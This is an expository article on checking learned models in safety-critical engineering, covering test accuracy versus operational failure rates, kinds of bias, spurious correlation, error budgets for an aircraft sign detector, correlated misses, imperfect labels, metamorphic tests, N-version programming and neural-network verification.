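# Checking the answers of learned models in engineering: bias, spurious correlation and the limits of accuracy

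## What counts as a right answer from a learned model

A learned model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from data. No programmer writes the rule out; a fitting procedure adjusts it until it reproduces a large set of examples. Engineers use such models to find faults in machinery, detect people and vehicles in camera images, stand in for slow simulations and write code. In many of these jobs a wrong answer can injure someone or wreck equipment, and a high test score is less reassuring than it looks. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault*, found that models diagnosing bearing faults from vibration reached almost 100% accuracy when the same bearings appeared in training and testing, while on raw signals from new bearings a network averaged an AUROC of only 55%. (The AUROC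 is the chance that a model scores a random faulty case above a random healthy one, so guessing earns 50%.)

### Fitting and testing

The usual way to fit such a model is supervised learning. Engineers collect $N$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ (a photograph, a second of vibration signal) with a label $y_i$ that gives the answer they want. The model is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, which in a large neural network run to millions or billions. A loss function $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how bad an output is. For an object detector it might count missed objects, wrong object types and errors in position. Training searches for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss over the examples small:

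$$R_{emp}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The answers for those $N$ examples are already known, so the loss that matters is the expected loss on future inputs, $R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[L(f_\theta(x), y)]$, where $P$ is the distribution of cases, which describes how often each kind of input occurs and with what right answer. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can calculate $R$ directly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that even a network with zero loss on its training data may err on new images. Statistical theory gives bounds on the expected loss, but they rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

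Engineers therefore estimate $R$ from examples they have held back. They fit $\theta$ on a training set, then use a separate validation set to choose settings that training does not change, such as the model's size. They use a test set for neither task and keep it until the end. If they pick whichever model does best on the test set, its score is no longer a fair estimate, because the choice depended partly on luck with those particular examples.

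The most common test score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the model answers correctly. Accuracy describes a population of inputs, so it can't show whether the answer for one particular input is right. Suppose a detector gets 970 of 1,000 test photographs right, with 10 errors on the 950 daylight photographs and 20 on the 50 night photographs. Its 97% accuracy is a fair forecast for a photograph drawn at random from the same mix. For a photograph that is visibly dark, 60% is a better forecast, though a rough one because it is based on only 50 cases. If half the photographs were taken at night, the same detector's accuracy would drop to about 79%.

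### Chance in a program that repeats itself

Many learned models give the same output every time they receive the same input, but we can still speak of their probability of failure because we don't know which inputs they will receive. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explained this for ordinary software. A program that fails on one input will fail on it again until someone removes the fault, but nobody can foresee when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. The uncertainty is like that of drawing from an urn that holds a ball of fixed colour for every possible input, black if the program fails on it and white if it doesn't.

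*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) carries the idea over to classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. Let $Op(x)$ be the operational profile, the probability distribution of the next input in use, and let $I(x)$ equal 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right. The probability of misclassification is then

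$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

which is the share of wrong answers in an endless run of independent inputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) has a matching definition for discrete inputs. For the invented detector, $\lambda$ is 0.03 under the original mix and about 0.21 when half the photographs come from night. All the randomness sits in $Op$. (A language model that writes code often draws its words at random as well, and its failure probability must then average over those draws too.)

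So a failure probability applies to a particular model in a particular environment. Littlewood made the same point about software in general, and added that no technique then available could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. The definition also assumes that each input is independent of the last. Successive frames from a car's camera break that assumption, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. A value of $\lambda$ per frame is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a miss that lasts long enough to matter.

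### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a model's answer is right may want to know whether the output matches the reference answer, whether the model reached it by a rule that will still work in use, or whether the whole system stays safe when the output is wrong. A good result on one of these questions is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

A test score measures how well a model's answers match a set of reference answers, which may be human labels, measurements or the results of a trusted calculation. When the answers are categories, each one either matches or doesn't. When the model predicts a quantity such as temperature or stress, someone must first decide how large a difference still counts as a match. The reference answers can also be wrong. To prepare image data, a person draws a box around each object and names it. The National Academies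 list missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong names among the things that damage a model's performance.

A model can match every reference answer in a test by using a rule that fails outside it. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. Such a system labels a bear in snow correctly, and the test counts that answer as right. Adding more test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs will not expose the problem, but changing the background and checking whether the answer changes might. For safety-critical systems, the National Academies set the more demanding goal of guaranteeing that every relationship a model has learned has a causal basis. They concede that the methods for this often need controlled interventions that may be hard to arrange.

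Whether a wrong output causes harm depends on the rest of the system and its surroundings. In 2018 an autonomous Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. The label "unknown object" was wrong, but it would still have been useful to a vehicle designed to slow down for anything it could not identify. Some errors are harmless, for example when radar detects an obstacle that the camera software missed. Harmful and harmless errors count equally toward $\lambda$, so it does not measure danger. Testing the integrated system in its real surroundings would measure danger better, but the National Academies found that methods for doing so are largely undeveloped and that most machine-learning research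 evaluates the model alone.

### The senses of "bias"

"Bias" always means systematic rather than random error, so more tests of the same kind will not average it away. Beyond that, people use the word for quite different things.

In measurement, bias is a consistent offset from the true value. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased, and so is a learned model that replaces a stress simulation and gives results 5 megapascals too low at heavy loads. Engineers need to check each range of loads separately, because offsets can cancel in the mean. If the same model gives results 5 megapascals too high at light loads, and the test contains as many light loads as heavy ones, the mean error is zero. A test can also be biased in this sense. Vieira and colleagues note that a model's performance on its own training data is an inherently optimistic measure of its predictive power.

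Sampling bias means that the training data contain a different mix of cases from those the model is used on. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. This bias often arises because developers use whatever data are convenient. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the view of Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, collected with no thought for the setting in which the model will be used.

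Bias can also mean unequal error, as when a pedestrian detector misses more children than adults, or more people at night than by day. Unrepresentative data are one cause, but representative data can also produce it, because training minimises an average over the examples. A condition that makes up 5% of the examples carries only 5% of the weight in that average, so the fitting procedure may gain more by improving the common cases at the expense of the rare ones. Deliberately making the training data unrepresentative can correct this, for example by including far more night photographs than would be collected in ordinary driving. A test set enriched in the same way is useful for comparing conditions, but its overall score needs reweighting before it estimates $\lambda$.

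### Spurious correlations and unfamiliar inputs

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the collected data but may not hold in use, such as the snow behind the bears. Vieira and colleagues imagine a vibration data set in which every recording of a bearing fault contains some interference that the healthy recordings lack. A model can then score perfectly by detecting only the interference. In a factory where the interference is unrelated to faults, the model will raise false alarms on healthy machines and miss faults in damaged ones.

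An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or range than the training data. The National Academies give the example of a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions beat the drone easily, because its training had not prepared it for the new course.

Spurious correlation and being out of distribution are separate problems, though they often occur together. A spurious correlation is a defect in the rule the model has learned, and an ordinary input, such as an image of a bear standing on grass, can expose it. Being out of distribution is a relation between an input and the training data, and the model may happen to answer such an input correctly. The range of the training data may also differ from the operating conditions, which are the inputs and circumstances in which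 engineers specify that the system will work. If the specification includes fog and the training data contain none, every foggy image is within the specification but out of distribution. With images, it is hard to say where the training data end because, as the National Academies observe, every image is far from every other when one compares raw pixels.

### Average case and worst case

How serious such failures look depends on which figure is reported. Frueh writes that Dietterich, at a webinar on the National Academies study, said machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high. Suppose engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, and scenario $s$ has error rate $e_s$ and makes up a share $p_s$ of use. The average error is then $\sum_s p_s e_s$, and the worst-case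 error is $\max_s e_s$. The invented detector's average error rose from 3% to 21% as night made up a larger share of use, while its worst-case error stayed at 40%.

"Worst case" here means the worst scenario, not the worst single input, which testing could not find because there are far too many possible images. Each $e_s$ is an average over one scenario, so an engineer who groups fog, dusk and unlit roads under "night" can hide a very high error on one of them behind a less alarming average. Even so, this is a real change of target. The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical work, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight, and that engineers must redesign them to hold a verified level of accuracy in all their operating conditions. Error targets can differ between scenarios, and should be much lower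 where mistakes cause severe harm.

The National Academies also compare 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs (the figure dates from a 2019 paper), with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, which they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They judge that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. The two figures are hard to compare because the 97.0% applies to each photograph, while the $10^{-9}$ comes without a unit. Littlewood gives the same figure for aircraft flight control as a probability of failure per flight hour. Converting between the two kinds of rate depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and only a full second of misses is dangerous. If errors were independent, ten misses in a row would have a probability of $0.03^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, and the gap would vanish. But the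 ten pictures show the same scene, so errors will tend to occur together and no engineer could rely on that calculation. The National Academies' judgement therefore seems right, but it depends more on the clustering of errors than on the two figures.

George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told the webinar that the two communities also design differently. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works in every environment. For the invented detector, banning night driving would cut the error rate from 3% to about 1% without retraining. That is still far too high if any single error could kill, so the National Academies look to the rest of the system to reduce the remaining risk, through extra sensors and mechanisms that detect faults.

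Checking a learned model therefore starts from the possible harm and reaches the model's scores only later. In order, engineers:

1. set a tolerable error rate, working back from the harm an error could do;
2. obtain reference answers and find out how far to trust them;
3. divide the data so that the test resembles use;
4. choose scores that keep missed faults apart from false alarms;
5. work out how many tests the claim needs;
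6. test for bias across conditions and groups, for spurious correlations, and for inputs unlike the training data;
7. decide on release by means of a safety case (a structured argument, with its evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use), and keep checking in service.

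## From a hazard to a tolerable error rate

In civil aviation, failures with worse effects must be rarer. Engineers set the maximum failure rate per flight hour or per flight, whereas tests of a learned model usually give an error rate per image. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center shows how to derive a per-image limit from a per-flight limit. His example is a system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network classifies each image as showing a sign or not, and a fixed rule uses a run of these results to decide whether to alert the crew.

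### From severity to an allowance

The alert is meant to keep aircraft out of areas closed to them, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the opposite direction. Pilots watch for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case their attention lapses. Pai therefore treats a missing alert as a "minor" failure, meaning one that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows minor failures a probability of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour, a million times the $10^{-9}$ that applies to flight control.

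The sign detector can't have all of that allowance, because other parts can also cause a missing alert. Engineers divide it up using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the unwanted event to the failures that could produce it. Here the possible causes are failures in the cockpit warning system, the braking controller or the sign detector, and random hardware faults, among others. Any one of these is enough to cause a missing alert, so their small probabilities roughly add up, and each can be given a share of the total. By convention, engineers assign probabilities only to hardware failures, while careful development is supposed to keep errors out of software. Pai departs from this by assigning a failure probability to the learned model as well.

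The detector's share is $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight, about a tenth of what the hourly limit allows over the assumed four-hour flight. A flight passes two No Entry signs on average, so Pai halves the figure to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. He states this limit per taxi operation, but because he halved it, it is easiest to read as a limit per sign, which would allow the system to fail to report one sign in 5,000.

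### Confirming a sign from twelve images

An alert is useful only if the aircraft can still stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The network has to detect signs up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise one. Pai uses 12 images in this window, so the camera must deliver about ten a second.

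The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven or more misses therefore mean no alert. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the number of misses $M$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of placing them among the 12 images. At $p = 0.124$ the sum is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the whole allowance. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. The term for seven misses is then $792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-5}$, and the remaining terms raise the total to about $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the allowance.

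So a network that misses a tenth of all images can, on this calculation, support a system that misses one sign in 20,000. But doubling the miss rate $p$ to 0.2 makes the system fail nearly 80 times as often. The result also depends on the formula. Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which used a different distribution and derived a maximum miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. Under the binomial formula, a system with those values fails at a rate of about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the allowance.

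### When misses come together

The 12 images span little more than a second, so misses will tend to cluster, as they do in successive frames from a car's camera. Suppose the network detects nine out of ten signs in every image and misses the other one in every image. Its per-image miss rate is still 0.1, but the system fails on one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts. The table gives this case and others.

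| Pattern of misses | Per-image miss rate | Signs without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses images at random | 10% | 0.005% |
| It misses 1 sign in 100 throughout, and other images at random | 10% | 1% |
| It misses 1 sign in 10 throughout, and nothing else | 10% | 10% |
| It misses the first 5 images of every sign, and nothing else | 42% | 0% |

A system with a per-image miss rate of 10% can therefore be well inside its allowance or exceed it by a factor of 500. A system can also meet the allowance with a far higher miss rate, as in the last row, where the network fails on distant signs but always recognises them closer up. The allowance limits the share of signs that the network misses for most of the approach to one in 5,000, however well it does on all the others.

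Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, so the network's answers to them are not independent and the binomial formula's conditions do not hold. He defends the formula by saying he uses it only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated images against all the requirements, including the allowance of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten would meet the per-image limit but fail this check.

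The defence holds if engineers test whole sequences, but then the per-image limit is little more than a design target. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the allowance "by construction", which is true only if misses are independent. He calls them a tolerable worst case, reasoning that random failure lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. That seems too generous, since a difficult sign would cause consistent failure, which is worse than random failure. Engineers also cannot count each image of such a sign as one of the 26,393 independent samples that Pai calculates for his example.

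The same difficulty arises on the road. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) derived a crash probability for an automated car approaching a stopped car. The automated car detects other cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it in nine successive frames, and five more frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames in an approach from 40 kilometres per hour. From tests on recorded scenes, they put the miss rate at no more than 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. At those rates, if misses are independent of one another, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is $1.15 \times 10^{-5}$ in ordinary scenes and $2.06 \times 10^{-3}$ in crowded ones.

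Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk, partly because data are scarce. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowds, and the limit for crowded scenes is higher only because the test contained so few of these frames (67). The final bound, $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$, applies to each frame, so at ten frames a second it allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The bound is cautious because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every 14 misses.

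The assumption that errors are independent is not a cautious one. Salay and colleagues point out that errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, but a car whose surface reflects laser light badly will keep causing them. They concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame, and they propose a separate formula for such cars.

Simulations support the emphasis on long gaps in detection. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) replaced a simulated car's perception with a model of its errors, so that they could vary the overall detection rate and the typical gap length separately. The car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. Gap length mattered much more, and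 the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

Short gaps were not always harmless, though. When a pedestrian crossed in front of the simulated car, frequent brief losses of tracking kept the software from estimating the pedestrian's speed. As the chance of losing track approached one half, the software could no longer predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. The number and pattern of misses a system can tolerate therefore depend on how the rest of the software uses the detections.

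A calculation that assumes independence can still be used soundly to prove that a system is unsafe. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses it this way, treating independence as the most optimistic assumption available. If the vehicle misses its safety target even under that assumption, the fault lies with the system and not with an overcautious analysis.

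### Backups that fail at the same time

A second detector, a pilot or a monitoring program can catch some of a learned model's errors. If the model fails with probability $P(A)$, and its backup fails in a fraction $P(B \mid A)$ of those cases, both fail with probability

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose two sign detectors each miss one sign in 100, and either can raise the alert. If their failures are independent, both miss one sign in 10,000, which is within Pai's allowance. If the second detector also misses a fifth of the signs that the first misses, both miss one in 500, which is ten times the allowance.

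Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built such a pair. Their monitor compares the outputs of two neural networks and marks the result as invalid unless they agree on the type of sign and roughly on its position. To keep the networks from sharing errors, the team gave them different designs and programming languages, assigned them to different developers, and trained them on images from two different flight simulators. They identify shared training data as a significant cause of common errors. However, both sets of images still had to meet the same specification, which named three airports and four kinds of weather. The monitor also can't detect when both networks miss a sign, because their outputs then agree.

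For trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, chose a voter that errs on the safe side by reporting an obstacle as soon as either of two channels detects one. They judged that a single learned channel could not reach the tolerable rate for a driverless freight train, $10^{-7}$ missed obstacles per hour. They calculated that three two-channel modules together could reach it with cameras alone, at speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour. The result depends on the channels failing independently, so they prefer to build one channel without any learned model, and they require a statistical test of independence in every case. The test matters because the cameras view the same track, so fog can impair them all at once.

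A monitor that is simpler than the main channel and checks only whether the output is plausible has a narrower use. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that such a monitor can detect only some of the main channel's errors, and that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor.

The requirement depends on how severe a failure would be, and a human operator can change that severity. Aviation engineers develop a system more rigorously the more severe its failure would be, using design assurance levels that run from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues place a sign detector at level D if it only informs a pilot who keeps full control, at C if it warns or brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a line without clearance, and at B or A if it helps to steer an aircraft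 that taxis by itself.

Without a pilot, Pai's rating of "minor" would no longer fit. If engineers made the allowance a million times stricter, the binomial formula would lower the per-image limit only from 0.124 to 0.016, which seems too easy. The real obstacle would be signs that the network misses in every image, because the new allowance would permit only one such sign in five billion.

Even with a pilot, the alert matters only when the pilot has overlooked the sign. Fog and darkness can hide a sign from both the pilot and the camera, so the relevant failure rate is the one for signs that pilots overlook, which may be much higher than the system's average. The pilot must also respond to the alert. According to Aerospace America, the developers of Runway Status Lights, which warn pilots of unsafe runways, had to consider that pilots might ignore or miss the lights even if the system never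 made an error.

Sometimes the backup or the controller is less reliable than the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) studies accidents in which perception and driving decisions can both fail. It found that the risk depended mostly on the failure rate of the driving decisions, because perception seldom failed. Piazzoni and colleagues found that their simulated car could not deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the road even when it had the pedestrian's exact position. In such a system, a stricter limit on the detector's miss rate would reduce the risk very little.

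### What the sign-detection case leaves out

Pai simplifies the calculation in several ways. He assumes that the camera works and is properly calibrated, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that the scene contains nothing else the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. He also leaves out the system's ability to brake by itself. He considers only stretches of taxiing where a sign is present, so the calculation excludes false alarms, although his fault tree lists them as a malfunction of the same detector under the same allowance. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If false alarms took up half the allowance, the limit of 0.1 on misses would still be strict enough, again assuming independence.

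The false-alarm rate would need its own, much lower limit, because an aircraft spends most of its time taxiing with no such sign in view. Suppose the network wrongly reported a sign in 10% of empty images, with errors independent from one image to the next. The probability of six or more false reports in 12 images would be about $5 \times 10^{-4}$. But ten minutes of taxiing contain some 500 separate runs of 12 images, so the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi operation in four. Raising the threshold above six would reduce false alerts but increase the number of missed signs.

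False alerts do more harm once a system can brake by itself, because they can cause unwanted braking, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) notes for cars. They can also stop a project when the system only gives warnings. Eggert, Howes and colleagues report in *Operational Evaluation of Runway Status Lights* that an earlier runway warning system was deferred because it gave too many false alerts.

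## Where the reference answers come from

Before engineers can show that a system misses no more than one sign in 5,000, they need to know where the signs were. They usually rely on people to label the images, and people make mistakes. If the labels are wrong for 3% of the signs, a perfect detector will seem to fail 150 times as often as allowed.

### Scoring against imperfect labels

Take a yes-or-no task in which the model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. The model agrees with the label when both are right and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors, the measured accuracy is

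$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A model with a true accuracy of 99%, tested on labels of which 3% are wrong, scores $0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.03 = 0.9606$, or 96.1%. About three-quarters of its apparent errors are errors in the labels. An engineer who knows the label error rate $e$ can calculate the true accuracy $a$ from the measured accuracy $A$ with $a = (A-e)/(1-2e)$, but the result is very sensitive to $e$. For the same score, an $e$ of 2% gives a true accuracy of 98.0%, while an $e$ of 4% gives an impossible value slightly above 100%.

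The formula no longer holds when the model and the labellers make the same mistakes, which is likely if the same people labelled the training data. Suppose the labellers always overlook pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, and these make up 3% of the cases. A model that has learned to overlook them too is right 97% of the time but scores 100%, because every shared mistake counts as a success. The better model still scores 96.1%, so an engineer who chooses by score will install the worse one. In general, if the model and the label are both wrong in a share $j$ of the cases, the measured accuracy is $a - e + 2j$.

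More test cases labelled by the same people won't reveal mistakes that the model shares with the labels. Rechecking a random sample can, if the checkers have better information than the original labellers, such as a second camera angle. The sample has to include cases where the model and the label agree, because rechecking only the disagreements takes less work but misses every mistake they share.

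### Repeat labels, experts and sensors

A majority vote among several labellers can correct individual mistakes. If three people each mislabel 3% of the cases, independently, the majority is wrong on only 0.26%. The rate at which two labellers disagree, which is $2e(1-e)$ if their mistakes are independent, also gives an estimate of their error rate $e$ without any known answers. Both calculations fail when there are cases that everybody mislabels. If half of each person's mistakes fall on such cases, two labellers disagree about 3% of the time, which suggests an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 3%. The majority is then wrong at least 1.5% of the time, however many people vote.

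Review by several experts can still leave many faults. In 2024 OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with tests that determine whether a solution is right. Three experts independently reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the problems, which found serious faults in at least 82 (59.4%). That is about a sixth of the whole set, even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

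Experts also differ over what counts as right. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes in the set, all of which the projects had already accepted. They worked without some of their usual automated checks, which may explain part of the gap. But they also rated these changes, on average, as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement seems to be about where to draw the line. When experts differ like this, a graded judgement keeps information that a yes-or-no label loses.

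Measurements have errors too. Suppose a model's predictions of stress are typically off by 3 megapascals and the strain gauge that checks them is typically off by 4. If the errors are independent, prediction and measurement will typically differ by $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ megapascals, and an engineer who knows the gauge's uncertainty can calculate the model's error from that difference. A constant offset is harder to deal with. If the gauge always reads 5 megapascals low and also supplied the training data, the model will have learned the offset, and the test will not reveal it, but checking the gauge against a separate standard will.

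### Checks that need no reference answer

Sometimes engineers have neither a label nor a measurement to compare with a model's answer, because they are using the model in place of a slow simulation that nobody has run for that design. They can still check whether the answer obeys rules that every correct answer must obey.

Suppose a model predicts how oil divides between two long, straight cooling pipes that leave one junction and meet again at another. Its inputs are the pipes' lengths and diameters and the total flow. This case is simple enough to have an exact answer, so we can see which checks would catch a mistake. For slow, smooth (laminar) flow $Q$ of oil with viscosity $\mu$ through a pipe of length $L$ and diameter $D$, the pressure drop is

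$$\Delta p = \frac{128\,\mu L Q}{\pi D^4}$$

Both pipes join the same two points, so their pressure drops are equal and the flows divide as

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_2} = \left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^4 \frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

If the pipes are equally long, one is twice as wide as the other and the total flow is 17 litres a minute, 16 litres go through the wide pipe and 1 through the narrow one. But suppose the model has learned to divide the flow in proportion to the pipes' cross-sections, and predicts 13.6 and 3.4. Whatever the narrow pipe cools will get less than a third of the oil that the engineer expects. The checks go as follows:

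1. Known limiting cases. Two identical pipes should carry equal flows, and a pipe that is almost closed should carry almost nothing. The model gets both right.
2. Units. The engineer confirms that the inputs have the units used in training. If someone enters both diameters in inches and the model expects millimetres, the predicted split doesn't change, because it depends only on their ratio. (In a prediction of pressure drop, the same slip would make the answer about 400,000 times too large, which is hard to overlook.)
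3. Conservation laws. Oil cannot vanish, so the two flows must add up to 17 litres. They do, and the wrong answer passes. Conservation of energy is a better check here, because it requires equal pressure drops. At the predicted flows, the drop in the narrow pipe would be four times that in the wide one.
4. An independent solver. A conventional flow program gives 16 and 1. Such programs are slow, so engineers run them on a sample of cases. If the same program produced the training data, the comparison shows only how well the model has copied it.
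5. Metamorphic tests. The engineer changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is known. When the two pipes swap places, the flows should swap too, and the model passes. Doubling the length of the narrow pipe should cut its flow from 1 litre to about 0.5. The model still predicts 3.4, so it fails.

The last test exposed the mistake without using the correct answer for either input. But a model that handled length correctly and used the third power of the diameter would pass every metamorphic test above, and only the energy check and the solver would reveal the error. Some models always pass a conservation check because their designers calculate the second flow by subtracting the first from the total, so passing is no evidence that the split is right.

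The engineer also has to know where each rule applies. Doubling the total flow should double the flow in each pipe, but only while the flow in both stays laminar. Once the flow in the wide pipe becomes turbulent, the split changes, and a correct model would fail the test.

### Programs that fail together

An old substitute for known answers is to run two separately written programs on many inputs and accept the output wherever they agree. This works only if the programs rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

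Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 conditions, many of them geometric. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

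Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities often failed on the same input. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

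The figure of 1,255 somewhat overstates the danger to an engineer who relies on agreement between programs. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted it as failing if any of them was wrong. Two failing programs could therefore give different outputs, and a comparison would expose them. Knight and Leveson also warned that they had studied only one small problem and their result might not extend to others. Supporters of the method still attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

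Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and revise code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them if the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several agents.

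Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting removed unusual mistakes but not those the programs shared, so about a third of the possible groups of three still failed, on about 416 inputs each on average and never on more than 419. Disagreement between two programs is therefore firm evidence that at least one is wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right, because they may share a mistake.

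### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that every input in a stated region gives an output that meets a stated condition, so it doesn't rely on sampling. The best-known example is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks replace a very large table of advice. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and both speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

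An engineer might ask for a proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards one's own, with both aircraft faster than 960 feet per second. The proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs that meet these conditions, but it does not cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away. It also does not show that the advice is good, because advising a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy the property too. A proof is still valid if the engineer wrote the property badly, but it is much less useful.

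Verifiers compute bounds on a network's output. In many networks each neuron calculates $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a verifier has to prove that a tiny network of this kind, $y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$, stays below 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these bounds alone allow $y$ to be as high as 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the region at $x = 1$. Below that point the second term is zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. Above it, $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. So $y$ never exceeds 1, which proves that it stays below 1.5. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the best tools now combine more refined bounding with this kind of splitting and run it on graphics processors.

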